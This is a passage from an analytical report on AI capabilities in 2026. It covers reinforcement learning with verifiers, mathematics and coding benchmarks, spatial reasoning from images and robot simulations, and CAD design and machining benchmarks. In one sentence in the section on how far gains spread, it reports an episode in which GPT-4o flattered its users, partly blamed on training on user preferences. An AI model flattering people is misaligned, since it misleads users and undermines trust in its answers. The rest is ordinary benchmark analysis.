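Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Sceptics note that a trained model beats its untrained version on the first try, but the untrained version catches up and then overtakes it if each gets enough tries. To them, this suggests that pretraining had already supplied every correct line of reasoning. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's successes are lucky. On a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model whose reliability they checked by hand. By that measure, the trained version of a mid-sized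 open model was ahead at every number of tries up to 1,024.

If reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining stored, a verifier would help little with skills that few people ever recorded, including much of machining. If it can build new skills, a good verifier could make up for missing records. Wen and colleagues' result favours the second view, though it comes from one pair of models and relies on a model's judgment of the reasoning. The mathematics of 2026 gives stronger support, because no one had recorded a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that pretraining could have stored. A sceptic can still argue that the proof recombines known techniques, of which mathematics has unusually many.

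### Mathematics and software by late 2026

High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record in 2025 by solving 13% of the problems in that benchmark's hardest tier. Epoch AI released a revised version in June 2026, with 43 problems in this tier, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the revised tier, and Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 13% to nearly 98%.

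Human referees have reached similar conclusions. In October, First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. Astra, used by itself, got seven right for $36. ProofCouncil, software that calls Astra many times and checks its work, got nine right for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

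AI has also settled open questions in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain functions can be reversed, and credited Claude with finding it. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous bound of 240. Scientific American reported that in September an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and give a fluid infinite speed. OpenAI wrote the full proof in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were working on the same subject,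 also used Lean. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of their method. OpenAI denies this.

Announcements like these do not show how often AI fails. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao observed that people publicise successes but not failures, seldom disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much came from human guidance or earlier publications. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, addresses most of these complaints with a fixed list of 68 open problems from the collection associated with Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, for at most $300. Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. These results show that AI cannot yet settle hard open questions on demand, but they do not place it below expert level, because mathematicians had solved none of the 68.

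Progress in software has been large but less complete. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described its coding model working for an hour at a time to restructure a whole code base. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, up from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own database migration tasks, the score rose from 42.7% to 63.9%.

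Epoch AI's early-2025 essay predicted that AI would become superhuman first at "pure reasoning tasks", meaning tasks for which pretraining data holds plenty of relevant information and a program or another model can easily check solutions. It gave roughly a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 AI would beat the top mathematicians at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days. Nobody has held that contest, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results came more than a year before the deadline. The essay also expected AI that reliably operates ordinary software to arrive significantly later. Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such work that gives partial credit, so the predicted order has held, though the delay may be shorter than the essay implied.

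### Checking, data or effort

Karpathy, like Wei in the verifier's law, thinks code and mathematics advanced first mainly because a program can easily check the results. Epoch AI's essay argues that good data is also necessary. Others emphasise that labs worked hardest on the skills they could sell. Code and mathematics had all of these advantages, so their success fits each explanation equally well. The useful evidence comes from tasks that have some of the advantages but not others.

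A computer can play a board game using little time and computing power, and the rules determine exactly who won. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed the best human Go players by playing against itself, without studying any human games. So when a computer can fully simulate the rules of a task, a program can learn from its own checked attempts, without records of human work. Few physical tasks can be simulated this completely, although simulators can partly check some engineering work.

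Prose is hard to check, but the web holds more of it than anything else, and companies sell chatbots to hundreds of millions of people. The data and effort explanations therefore both predict fast progress in writing and consulting. The Decoder reports Karpathy's view that gains there have been smaller than in code and mathematics. This supports the checking explanation, but only weakly, because improvement is hard to see in a field without a clean metric.

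First Proof's results offer a better comparison because the field, the model and the problems stay the same. Referees judged seven of Astra's ten solutions correct but found adequate citations in only four, and they found the exposition generally weak. Mathematicians' papers contain many examples of good citation and careful exposition, but there is no automatic check like Lean for whether a proof credits the right people or reads well. The comparison cannot rule out that labs also cared less about these qualities.

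Other evidence points to developers' effort as a cause. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch AI's index scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra leads in mathematics with a record 170, but in software engineering it scores 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Both companies can use unit tests, Lean and the public web, so the difference probably comes from what each chose to work on, or from data it bought or collected. In First Proof's October test, a system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made major errors in every solution. Moonshot could use Lean too, which suggests that a verifier helps little without the money and expertise to exploit it.

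In a cleaner experiment, researchers could train one model in one field and change one thing at a time. They could make the grader wrong more often, remove part of the field's records from pretraining, or cut the budget, and then compare how much skill each change costs the model. Without such an experiment, the most informative cases will be fields with good ways to check answers, few records and little past investment, such as many spatial puzzles. If models improve quickly in these fields once labs start working on them, a lack of data was not the main obstacle, but it was if they improve only after someone collects thousands of human examples.

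On present evidence, how easily answers could be checked probably did the most to decide which of the well-recorded fields advanced first. The group-relative rule suggests that records matter before that stage, because the verifier has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds. If so, physical fields have two disadvantages, because models start with a lower success rate and each trial costs more.

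### How far the gains spread

Toner argues that the pace of AI depends on where else developers can grade hard problems automatically and how far gains in the graded fields carry over to other fields. For the lag argument, the questions are whether the shortage of verifiers in other fields will last and whether skill transfers well enough for the shortage not to matter.

Developers have tried to extend grading by having one language model mark another's work. OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write marking guides for answers to medical questions, which a model then applies. This approach can be used in almost any subject, but the marks may not reflect what people care about. Patel and AJ partly blame training on users' preferences for an episode in which GPT-4o flattered its users. Other researchers do without an outside grader. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm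 Reward* (2026) describes methods that treat a model's most common answer to a question as the correct one. That can work only where the correct answer is already the model's most common one, so it offers little to a model that plans machining jobs badly. The Decoder mentions rumours that OpenAI had a verifier for all fields, but reports that nothing concrete had come of them.

There is some evidence of spillover. Toner cites a 2022 evaluation in which models with extra training on code consistently beat text models at reasoning, even on problems in plain English. Reasoning models have also learned to break problems into parts and to notice mistakes and try again, which is useful well beyond mathematics. It is harder to tell how much of a new model's improvement comes from spillover. The table shows some of the scores in OpenAI's announcement of Astra.

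| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| Internal design tasks | Professional work | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| HealthBench Professional | Health | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |

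The small gains in design and health suggest limited spillover, but one of the coding tests barely improved either. The large gain on AutomationBench does not prove spillover, because OpenAI also trained Astra specifically for professional work. Toner had the same difficulty with Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research tool. It performed well outside mathematics and code, but OpenAI had trained it on browsing tasks, so outsiders could not tell how much the earlier training had contributed.

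AI models do worse on real work than most benchmarks suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. These were desk jobs, so superhuman ability in mathematics has not yet fully carried over even to office work.

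Toner guessed in 2025 that automatic grading would reach a few more fields, and that models would then need only small, hand-picked sets of examples for many others, perhaps hundreds or thousands per set. It was uncertain how much each set could cover. One might cover the whole job of a personal assistant, or booking flights might need a set of its own. The same uncertainty applies to a machine shop. Recording a few thousand jobs would be affordable if they taught a model machining in general, but much less so if every material and type of machine needed its own few thousand.

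## Reasoning about space from images

Of the four kinds of physical and spatial task, reasoning about space from images is the most like mathematics, because programs can generate and check an unlimited number of problems. Models still do worse than people on much of it, partly because of how they process images.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text converted into lists of numbers. To give it an image, a program usually cuts the picture into small squares called patches, and a neural network called the vision encoder converts these into lists of numbers called visual tokens. The language model processes them alongside the words of the question. Companies rarely publish the details for their best models, but as a rough estimate, at one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels becomes 60 × 34 = 2,040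 tokens, each covering about a thousand pixels.

Fine position is hard to preserve when a model turns each square of an image into a list of numbers. A line two pixels wide fills a sixteenth of each 32-pixel square it crosses, and the list has to record the line's exact position along with colour, texture and content. Encoders often learn by matching pictures with captions, and a caption seldom depends on whether a line stops three pixels further left, but the correct reading of an engineering drawing may depend on it.

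A photograph doesn't show the back of a box, and a small box close to the camera can look the same as a large one further away. People fill in what is missing from experience, or walk round the box. If each frame of a video arrives as its own set of tokens, a model also has to match every object it follows from one frame to the next, because the tokens don't identify it as the same object.

A person who is unsure of what they see can look again and pick up more detail. Current models, according to *An Exam for Active Observers*, encode an image once, as a fixed sequence of tokens. A model can shift its attention among those tokens while it reasons, but it cannot recover detail that the encoder dropped. A tool that crops and enlarges part of the image can supply that detail if the model chooses the right part. In *3DHarnessBench* (2026), models inspected a three-dimensional object and wrote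 code to reproduce it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 8 tool calls, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Gemini's reconstructions improved substantially when the researchers gave it views that Claude Fable 5 had collected, so part of its weakness was in choosing where to look.

### Recognising objects and modelling a scene

To recognise a chair, a model only has to attach a name to a region of the picture. To represent the scene usefully, it must also capture how far away the chair is, which way it faces, what stands behind it and what would happen if someone pushed it. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested Astra and five other general-purpose models on 55 vision benchmarks and found roughly this difference. Astra beat a specialised program at locating objects in a flat picture, by 89.1 to 78.4, and matched people at reasoning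 about two-dimensional layouts, with 96.0 against 95.8. But on questions about three-dimensional scenes and multiple views, it scored 89.6 and people scored 94.1. When it had to reconstruct a scene's geometry from several views, its error was 2.3 times that of a specialised network. Its estimates of depth, the distance from the camera to each point, captured the broad layout but smoothed over edges and fine surfaces.

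The specialised network also works from images, so the geometry is in the images, but Astra recovers less of it. Astra also trails people at recognition, scoring 77.0 to their 98.9 on a group of tests that the researchers picked for their difficulty.

Researchers at Stanford AI Lab tested the scene model directly by having models write out a map of every object they had observed. Six models, including the older GPT-5.2, did far better when they received their surroundings as text than as images. Apparently, these models could reason about a layout described in words, but did so much less well when they had to work out the layout from images themselves.

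### Tangled ropes and hedge mazes

*An Exam for Active Observers* introduced ActiveVision in July 2026, a benchmark of pictures that are hard to describe in words. It has 17 kinds of task with five images each. In some, the model counts things spread across the whole picture, such as closed loops in a tangle. In others, it follows a path, such as a rope whose labels it must list in order through the crossings, or compares shapes in different parts of the image. A program first draws random shapes at random positions, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then redraws the result as a realistic photograph, turning loops into ropes on driftwood or maze walls into hedges. Twenty scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations, far more than a short description can hold, so a model that reasons from a one-sentence summary of the picture will usually lack the information it needs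 to answer.

The three people who averaged 96.1% took about half a minute per image. GPT-5.5 had the best score of any model, 10.6%, but got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which led many reasoning and coding rankings at the time, scored 3.5%, or three images out of 85. When the researchers removed the picture as a control, GPT-5.5 got two right.

Models undercounted, and by more as scenes grew more crowded. On three of the path-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never listed a whole path correctly. On two tasks that required naming where two panels differed, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest reasoning settings. Extra reasoning generally helped little. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest multiplied the cost almost a hundredfold and raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6%.

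Letting Fable 5 write and run its own image-analysis programs helped more. It solved 50.6% of the images this way, though each image cost $7.63 and took nearly 14 minutes. The programs did well on tasks that reduce to measurement, such as matching a template, and badly on realistic textures. In one maze, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and joined two openings that had no path between them, and the model accepted the false route despite having a picture of it.

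A comparison with plainer mazes suggests how much the photographic rendering matters. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models images of 110 plain grid mazes, ranging from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 cells, and GPT-5.5 solved 92%. It solved none of the five mazes in ActiveVision. Although five is a small sample, a model with a true success rate of 92% would fail all five only about three times in a million. A model can copy a grid maze into text cell by cell and then search for the path, which language models do well, but a winding path between hedges has no cells to copy.

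### Browser puzzles and simulated homes

TuringSpace, a set of 125 browser puzzles that Ding and colleagues released in November, is easier in two respects. The pages are clean renderings, and the model receives a new screenshot after every click or drag. The puzzles are in five groups of 25, and each has three versions.

| Kind of puzzle | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
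| Relations in a fixed scene, such as what hides or supports what | 97.3% | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Rotating, folding or cutting an object in the mind | 92.0% | 85.3% | 74.7% |
| Moving objects and correcting after each result | 93.3% | 85.3% | 64.0% |
| Planning several moves ahead | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| Following a scene over time | 94.7% | 52.0% | 54.7% |
| All puzzles | 94.1% | 74.1% | 65.3% |

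Astra did worst on scenes that unfold over time. A likely cause is the matching problem, in which the model has to keep track of which object is which from frame to frame. Slowness cannot be the cause, because there is no time limit and the player advances the scene one frame at a time, through at most 16 frames. Astra did much better on puzzles that involve moving objects, where a misjudged drag is visible in the next screenshot. It solved all three versions of a puzzle 80.0% of the time in that group, the same rate as people.

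Astra solved every version of 58.4% of the puzzles across all the groups. Its overall average of 74.1% implies that it succeeded on the remaining 41.6% a little over a third of the time. The level gap therefore comes from a minority of puzzles that Astra often fails, rather than from occasional errors spread evenly over all of them.

Ding and colleagues sorted 380 failures by the three strongest models by cause. Misreading the screenshot was the deciding cause in 57.1% of them, and none came from an inability to click on the intended spot. They also studied 293 failures by three models whose full reasoning is visible. In 68% of these, the decisive wrong belief appeared within the first two steps. Doubts about that belief appeared at some point in the reasoning in 89% of the attempts, but the model abandoned the belief in only 7.5%. In 74%, the model reported some detail that was not in the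 screenshot. Another model labelled the failures, though a researcher who checked 50 cases agreed with 92% of its labels. If the labels are about right, an early misreading is hard to undo, which would help to explain why longer reasoning often improves results so little.

*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of a simulated robot in 27 furnished environments with up to 13 rooms each. The model chooses actions such as moving, looking, opening a cupboard or picking something up, and the simulator carries them out, so the model does not have to control joints or grip. A typical task is to count the mugs in a home where one mug is in a closed cupboard. Others involve estimating the width of a gap to within 10 centimetres, or fetching a particular object and putting it somewhere else. An attempt succeeds only if the answer is right and the simulator's records show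 that the robot made the necessary observations. One model correctly reported six mirrors but got no credit because it had observed only five.

Astra succeeded on 69.2% of the 250 tasks, and the runner-up, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 46.8%. People succeeded on 84.0%, about 15 points more than Astra, but that figure could easily be several points off because it comes from a sample of 100 tasks with one person attempting each. Astra took fewer actions per task than people did, averaging 44 against 54. But it made more mistakes when it had good evidence. In the episodes that passed the benchmark's strictest checks on what the robot had observed, Astra's result was wrong 15.9% of the time, compared with 4.1% for people.

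Ran and colleagues then gave the models better information in stages on 139 of the questions and pooled the answers of all seven models they had tested.

| What the models had when answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Their own exploration | 45.2% |
| Their own exploration, with all their earlier images of the relevant objects | 49.4% |
| The same exploration, with additional views that include objects they had missed | 58.4% |
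| A complete set of views from a good route | 64.9% |
| The same complete set, with depth measurements and camera positions | 77.6% |

Good views raised accuracy by about 20 points and measured geometry by another 13, but more than a fifth of the answers were still wrong. This split is approximate because some stages changed several things at once. Most of the seven models are also much weaker than Astra. Still, the results suggest that looking in the right places and turning pictures into distances are separate difficulties, and that neither accounts for the whole shortfall.

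### From July to November

The best score was 10.6% on ActiveVision in July, and 74.1% on TuringSpace and 69.2% on ROAM-Bench in November. These scores don't form a single trend, because both the tests and the models changed. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.5% on ActiveVision, and its successor Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 44.5% on TuringSpace. Unless the models' vision improved enormously in three months, most of that difference comes from the puzzles.

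Measuring progress requires testing different models on the same tasks, which ROAM-Bench does. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, succeeded on 19.2% of them. A rise of 50 points from Sol to Astra is very fast for one generation, and it makes it hard to argue that spatial reasoning is stuck. It is unknown whether the gains extend to tracing ropes and counting in cluttered photographs, because nobody appears to have published an ActiveVision score for Astra or any other model released since July. Given its results elsewhere, Astra would probably score above 10.6% on ActiveVision, but the other tests don't indicate by how much.

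### Why ARC-AGI-3 looks solved

The level gap has already closed on one visual test. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours, and players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score for each game level depends on the square of the ratio of a typical person's action count to the player's, so a player who takes twice as many actions earns a quarter of the credit. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

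The 99.9% score depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and actions back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, Astra reached 99.9%, and in a run at the highest reasoning setting it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The games were the same, so the lower score had more to do with memory than with sight.

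ARC-AGI-3 leaves no ambiguity about what each image shows. Each frame is a grid of 4,096 squares, each in one of 16 colours, so a program can write out the whole frame as text without losing anything. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a setup that supplies every frame as both text and an image. The grid has no texture, shadow or camera angle, and nothing moves until the player acts. The foundation designed it this way to test reasoning rather than perception. Astra used this simplicity to compress each game into a private shorthand. One of its notes records that the player is at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west, which is enough for that game. A similar note about a tangle of ropes would leave out the bends and crossings that the answer depends on.

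Even on a grid, the form of the input can greatly affect a model's performance. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. With the raw grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24. With a picture, a written breakdown of the scene and the ability to run search code, it needed 6, fewer than the ten or so that people take. This was a single trial on a single level, but the result is plausible because in a long list of numbers the square directly below another comes 64 places later, and the model has to work out that the two touch.

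Banwait concludes that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, citing a game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% with a hand-built harness, even though it received the frames in the usual format. The same harness left it at 0.0% on another game. The two views may be closer than they look, because a hand-built harness can do some of the model's perceiving for it. In both accounts, models play well once the grid has been turned into objects and rules, and that conversion is unusually easy in ARC-AGI-3.

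### Missing practice or a limit of the architecture

Ding and colleagues' training experiment bears on why the conversion is hard elsewhere. Training on worked solutions, computed by the same programs that generate the puzzles, raised a small open model's score on new puzzles from 1.6% to 33.1%. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, has only nine billion parameters, the adjustable strengths of its internal connections. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 32.0%, and Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion, scored 30.7%. The lead over Kimi K3 is too small to mean much, since the small model's score varied by about six points between versions of the puzzles. But it matched models more than 250 times its size, which shows that size helps little without relevant practice.

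Several details favour practice over architecture as the explanation. The researchers froze the vision encoder and changed only the language model, so the small model's visual tokens must already have contained information that it had not learned to use. Among the other benchmarks, the score rose most, from 38.3% to 58.1%, on one that involves pointing at objects or empty spaces in photographs of robot workspaces, although the training included no robot data. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on one version of the puzzles rose from 29.6% to 74.4% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest. The network was the same at every setting, so the encoder cannot have been the obstacle for many of these puzzles.

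The gains were uneven. The trained model scored 53.3% on relations in a fixed scene, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 44.0%, and 44.0% on scenes that unfold over time, not far behind Astra. On tasks that require moving objects and correcting after each result, it scored 16.0%, against Astra's 85.3%. This may be because the recorded solutions contain only correct moves, so the model never practised recovering from a mistake. Reinforcement learning would provide that practice, and the puzzles already have the verifiers it requires.

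The case for a limit in the architecture rests mainly on ActiveVision, where more reasoning barely helped, and on the errors in depth and reconstruction made by all six models in Rasheed and colleagues' study. If the encoder discards the exact path of a thin rope, the language model cannot recover it through practice. An experiment could settle much of this. Because a program generates ActiveVision's images and their answers, researchers could train a model on thousands of them with the encoder frozen, then repeat the training with an encoder that can also learn. If the model with the frozen encoder approached human scores, the problem was a lack of practice, but if only the second model did, the encoder was the limit.

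Lack of practice seems to explain most of the level gap on puzzles like TuringSpace's better than a limit of the present architecture does, but for tracing and precise measurement it is unclear which is the better explanation. An architectural limit would not be permanent, since specialised networks already recover geometry from images far more accurately than Astra does, and a general-purpose model can use them as tools. Programs can generate endless spatial puzzles with solutions for models to practise on, but such practice is much harder to arrange for a machining job or a robot's grip.

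## Mechanical design and machining

A mechanical engineer has to solve a spatial problem and then describe the object precisely enough for strangers to make it. A machinist has to work out how to cut it from metal without bending it or placing a clamp over the area to be cut. General-purpose models made large gains in both jobs during 2026, but how large the gains look depends heavily on what each test measures.

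### What a mechanical engineer produces

The main product of design work is a parametric CAD model. The designer draws a flat outline, sets its dimensions, stretches it into a solid, and then adds holes, pockets and rounded edges one at a time. The software records these steps, called features, in order. If the designer changes a plate's thickness from 8 to 10 mm, the software rebuilds everything that depends on it, so a hole defined as passing through the plate still does. The software uses the features to compute a boundary representation, or B-rep, an exact description of the part's faces and edges and how they meet. A designer can export the B-rep alone, but this discards the construction history, so changing the thickness then requires editing the surfaces directly.

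No machine cuts to an exact size, so the designer also specifies tolerances, the largest errors a part can have and still work. A 10.02 mm shaft will not turn in a 9.99 mm hole, though the difference is too small to see. Most products have several parts, and the designer decides where they touch and how they can move against each other, such as turning like a hinge or sliding like a drawer.

Someone then has to plan the cutting. On a lathe the workpiece spins against a tool, and on a milling machine the tool spins and moves across a clamped workpiece. The planner chooses a piece of raw material, called stock, and decides how to hold it, the order of the cuts, and the tool and speed for each. A part with features on several sides usually needs several setups, and the machinist grips it differently in each. In computer-controlled (CNC) machining, the result of the planning is G-code, a list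 of coordinates and commands for the machine.

### Shapes that look right and do not work

A coil spring can look right in a picture and still have the wrong end coils, and a gear is useless if its teeth do not mesh. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 17,900 CAD programs in 106 families of industrial parts. The parts that models produced could look right but have the wrong measurements. Models often got the outer shape right but lost the small features, and they tended to replace a twisted or helical form with a plain outline extended in a straight line.

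Other faults appear only when someone edits the part, so a test at one size could easily miss them. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) describes a generated program in which the radius of a flange also controlled the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. At the smallest flange radius, the stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference part.

Singh and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and only 432 of those (41.9%) also met the stated requirements and some basic manufacturing rules, such as walls at least 1 mm thick. The models did worse on assemblies. Given two bodies, a model had to choose the surfaces that touch, the type of joint and its exact position, and the joint then had to move correctly in a simulator. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, managed this for 19 of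 120 pairs, or 15.8%. Across all eight models, the first guess had the right pair of surfaces in 542 of 960 cases, but only 143 of those also had the right type of joint.

Singh and Dubey's *CADEngBench*, an abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, describes a smaller benchmark with the same name, on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 22 of 40 tasks. It is most likely an earlier version, because the two works share their lead authors and a four-level scheme that goes from whether the code runs to whether the physics is correct. Their scores are not comparable, because the smaller benchmark checks physics with formulas and the larger one with simulations. On the smaller benchmark, a specialised CAD model wrote code that produced a valid solid in 39 of 40 tasks, but only 2 of its parts behaved properly when their dimensions were changed.

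*RealCADBench* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tests models with descriptions, drawings and photographs of real industrial products. Programs by GPT-5.5 ran successfully on 93% of the single-part tasks, but the resulting surfaces overlapped the correct ones by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure is strict because it divides space into a grid of at most 96 cells a side and counts only the cells on the surface, so a face that is out of place by about 1% of the part's length can miss completely. The volumes overlapped by 0.38, which is still poor. For assemblies, the average volume overlap of six leading models was 0.23, compared with 0.41 for single parts reconstructed from photographs. The scoring rescales each answer before comparing it, so it cannot detect a part with the right shape but the wrong size.

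### Scoring an editable part

Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, tested newer models in September and required an editable file as well as the right shape. They work for gNucleus AI, which sells CAD software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but they have published the tasks and scoring code. In 30 of the 100 tasks the model builds a part from a written description, in another 30 it builds a part and then a modified version, and in the other 40 it reconstructs a part from an engineering drawing. The model works in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, and must save the construction history.

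Each part gets two scores between 0 and 1. The geometry score, *g*, compares volume, surface area and similar properties with a reference part. A volume error of up to 0.1% earns full credit for volume, and an error of 1% or more earns none. The specification score, *s*, checks the named dimensions:

*s* = max(0, 1 − *f* / min(*n*, 10))

Here *n* is the number of dimensions and *f* is the number that the checker finds wrong or cannot find. Ten failures reduce *s* to zero, however many dimensions the part has. The task score is the harmonic mean of *g* and *s*, 2*gs*/(*g* + *s*), which is zero if either is zero. For tasks with a modified version, the same formula combines the scores of the two parts.

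Two of the parts show how this works. One is a plate with triangular openings and 86 named dimensions, and the other is a forked connector with 44.

| Model | Part | *g* | Failed dimensions | *s* | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Plate | 0.998 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Plate | 0.500 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Plate | 0.445 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Connector | 0.265 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.419 |
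| Claude Opus 5 | Connector | 1.000 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.000 |

Opus 5.5 got 74 of the plate's 86 dimensions right and scored zero. Zero is a harsh measure of skill, but a workshop would probably scrap a plate with twelve wrong dimensions. Some of the twelve failures may be less serious, because the checker reads most dimensions from the sketches and features and fails any it cannot find.

Opus 5.5 nevertheless came first among the 13 systems, scoring 61.03% overall, followed by Astra at 56.87% and Fable 5.1 at 56.75%, when each model ran in its own company's coding agent. These scores are too close to rank the top systems reliably from 100 tasks. All the systems were AI agents, so the scores don't measure the gap between AI and engineers. Results were also erratic. Of the 1,300 attempts, 393 scored zero, and every system failed the same five build-and-modify tasks.

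| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Build from a description | 49.48% | 50.87% |
| Build, then modify | 36.52% | 39.69% |
| Reconstruct from a drawing | 62.64% | 84.66% |
| All tasks | 50.86% | 61.03% |

Models' strength on drawings is surprising, given how badly they trace ropes and read cluttered photographs. But an engineering drawing has the dimensions printed on it, so a model does not have to judge lengths by eye. When Zhang and colleagues replaced written editing instructions with a picture of the target part, which had no numbers on it, every model's score fell to nearly zero. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the reference models for the drawings had 9.1 features on average, against 5.2 for the parts built from descriptions, so the drawings did not simply show easier parts.

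The 56.87% here comes from a stricter test than Astra's 95.9% on BenchCAD. BenchCAD compares the finished geometry with a reference, whereas Chen and colleagues also require an editable history from which the checker can recover the named dimensions.

### Designs under load

A part can match its drawing and still break, so engineers check designs with finite-element analysis. A program divides the part into thousands of small blocks and calculates how forces pass between neighbouring blocks. The results include stresses, bending, natural frequencies of vibration and the load at which the part buckles.

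*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 engineering briefs with numerical requirements. One asks for the frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle that must survive a rollover without the structure near the driver's helmet moving more than 25 mm. Four models, each at two reasoning settings, made 400 first attempts, and none met every requirement. When the models tried again after seeing a report of the failures, one of the 400 new attempts did. GPT-5.5 then had up to ten attempts per brief, with increasingly detailed reports and pictures from 21 angles, and 9 of the 50 designs passed.

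Some of the nine passes came from real engineering changes. In one, a steel column that was too slender became a braced box, which kept it within its weight limit. Three others changed little of substance. According to Son and colleagues, those designs mostly had the right physics already and had failed because labels or mass entries were missing from the files. A verifier that rejects sound designs for missing entries makes models look worse than they are, and in training it would partly reward them for completing files correctly. The result of none in 400 therefore probably overstates the engineering failure, though even at the best setting the first attempts met only about a fifth of the requirements on average.

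Singh and colleagues used finite-element analysis differently, comparing the stress and bending of each generated part with those of a reference part under the same load. The best model's parts matched the reference in 46.3% of the comparisons that could run. The solver failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts, but another 573 stopped before reaching it, often because the program could not divide the part into blocks or find where the load should act.

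### Professional designers

The clearest comparison with people comes from the CAD company Autodesk. For *neuralCAD-Edit*, Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026) recruited ten designers with 8 to 13 years of experience and recorded 192 requests for changes to existing CAD models, most of them spoken while the designer pointed at the model or drew on it. A second designer and three AI models then carried out each request. Five experts rated each result from 1 to 7 on quality and on how well it followed the instruction, and a result counted as acceptable if its median rating was at least 5 on both.

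| Who made the change | Accepted by experts | Accepted by GPT 5.2 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Professional designer | 78% | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 25% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 15% |

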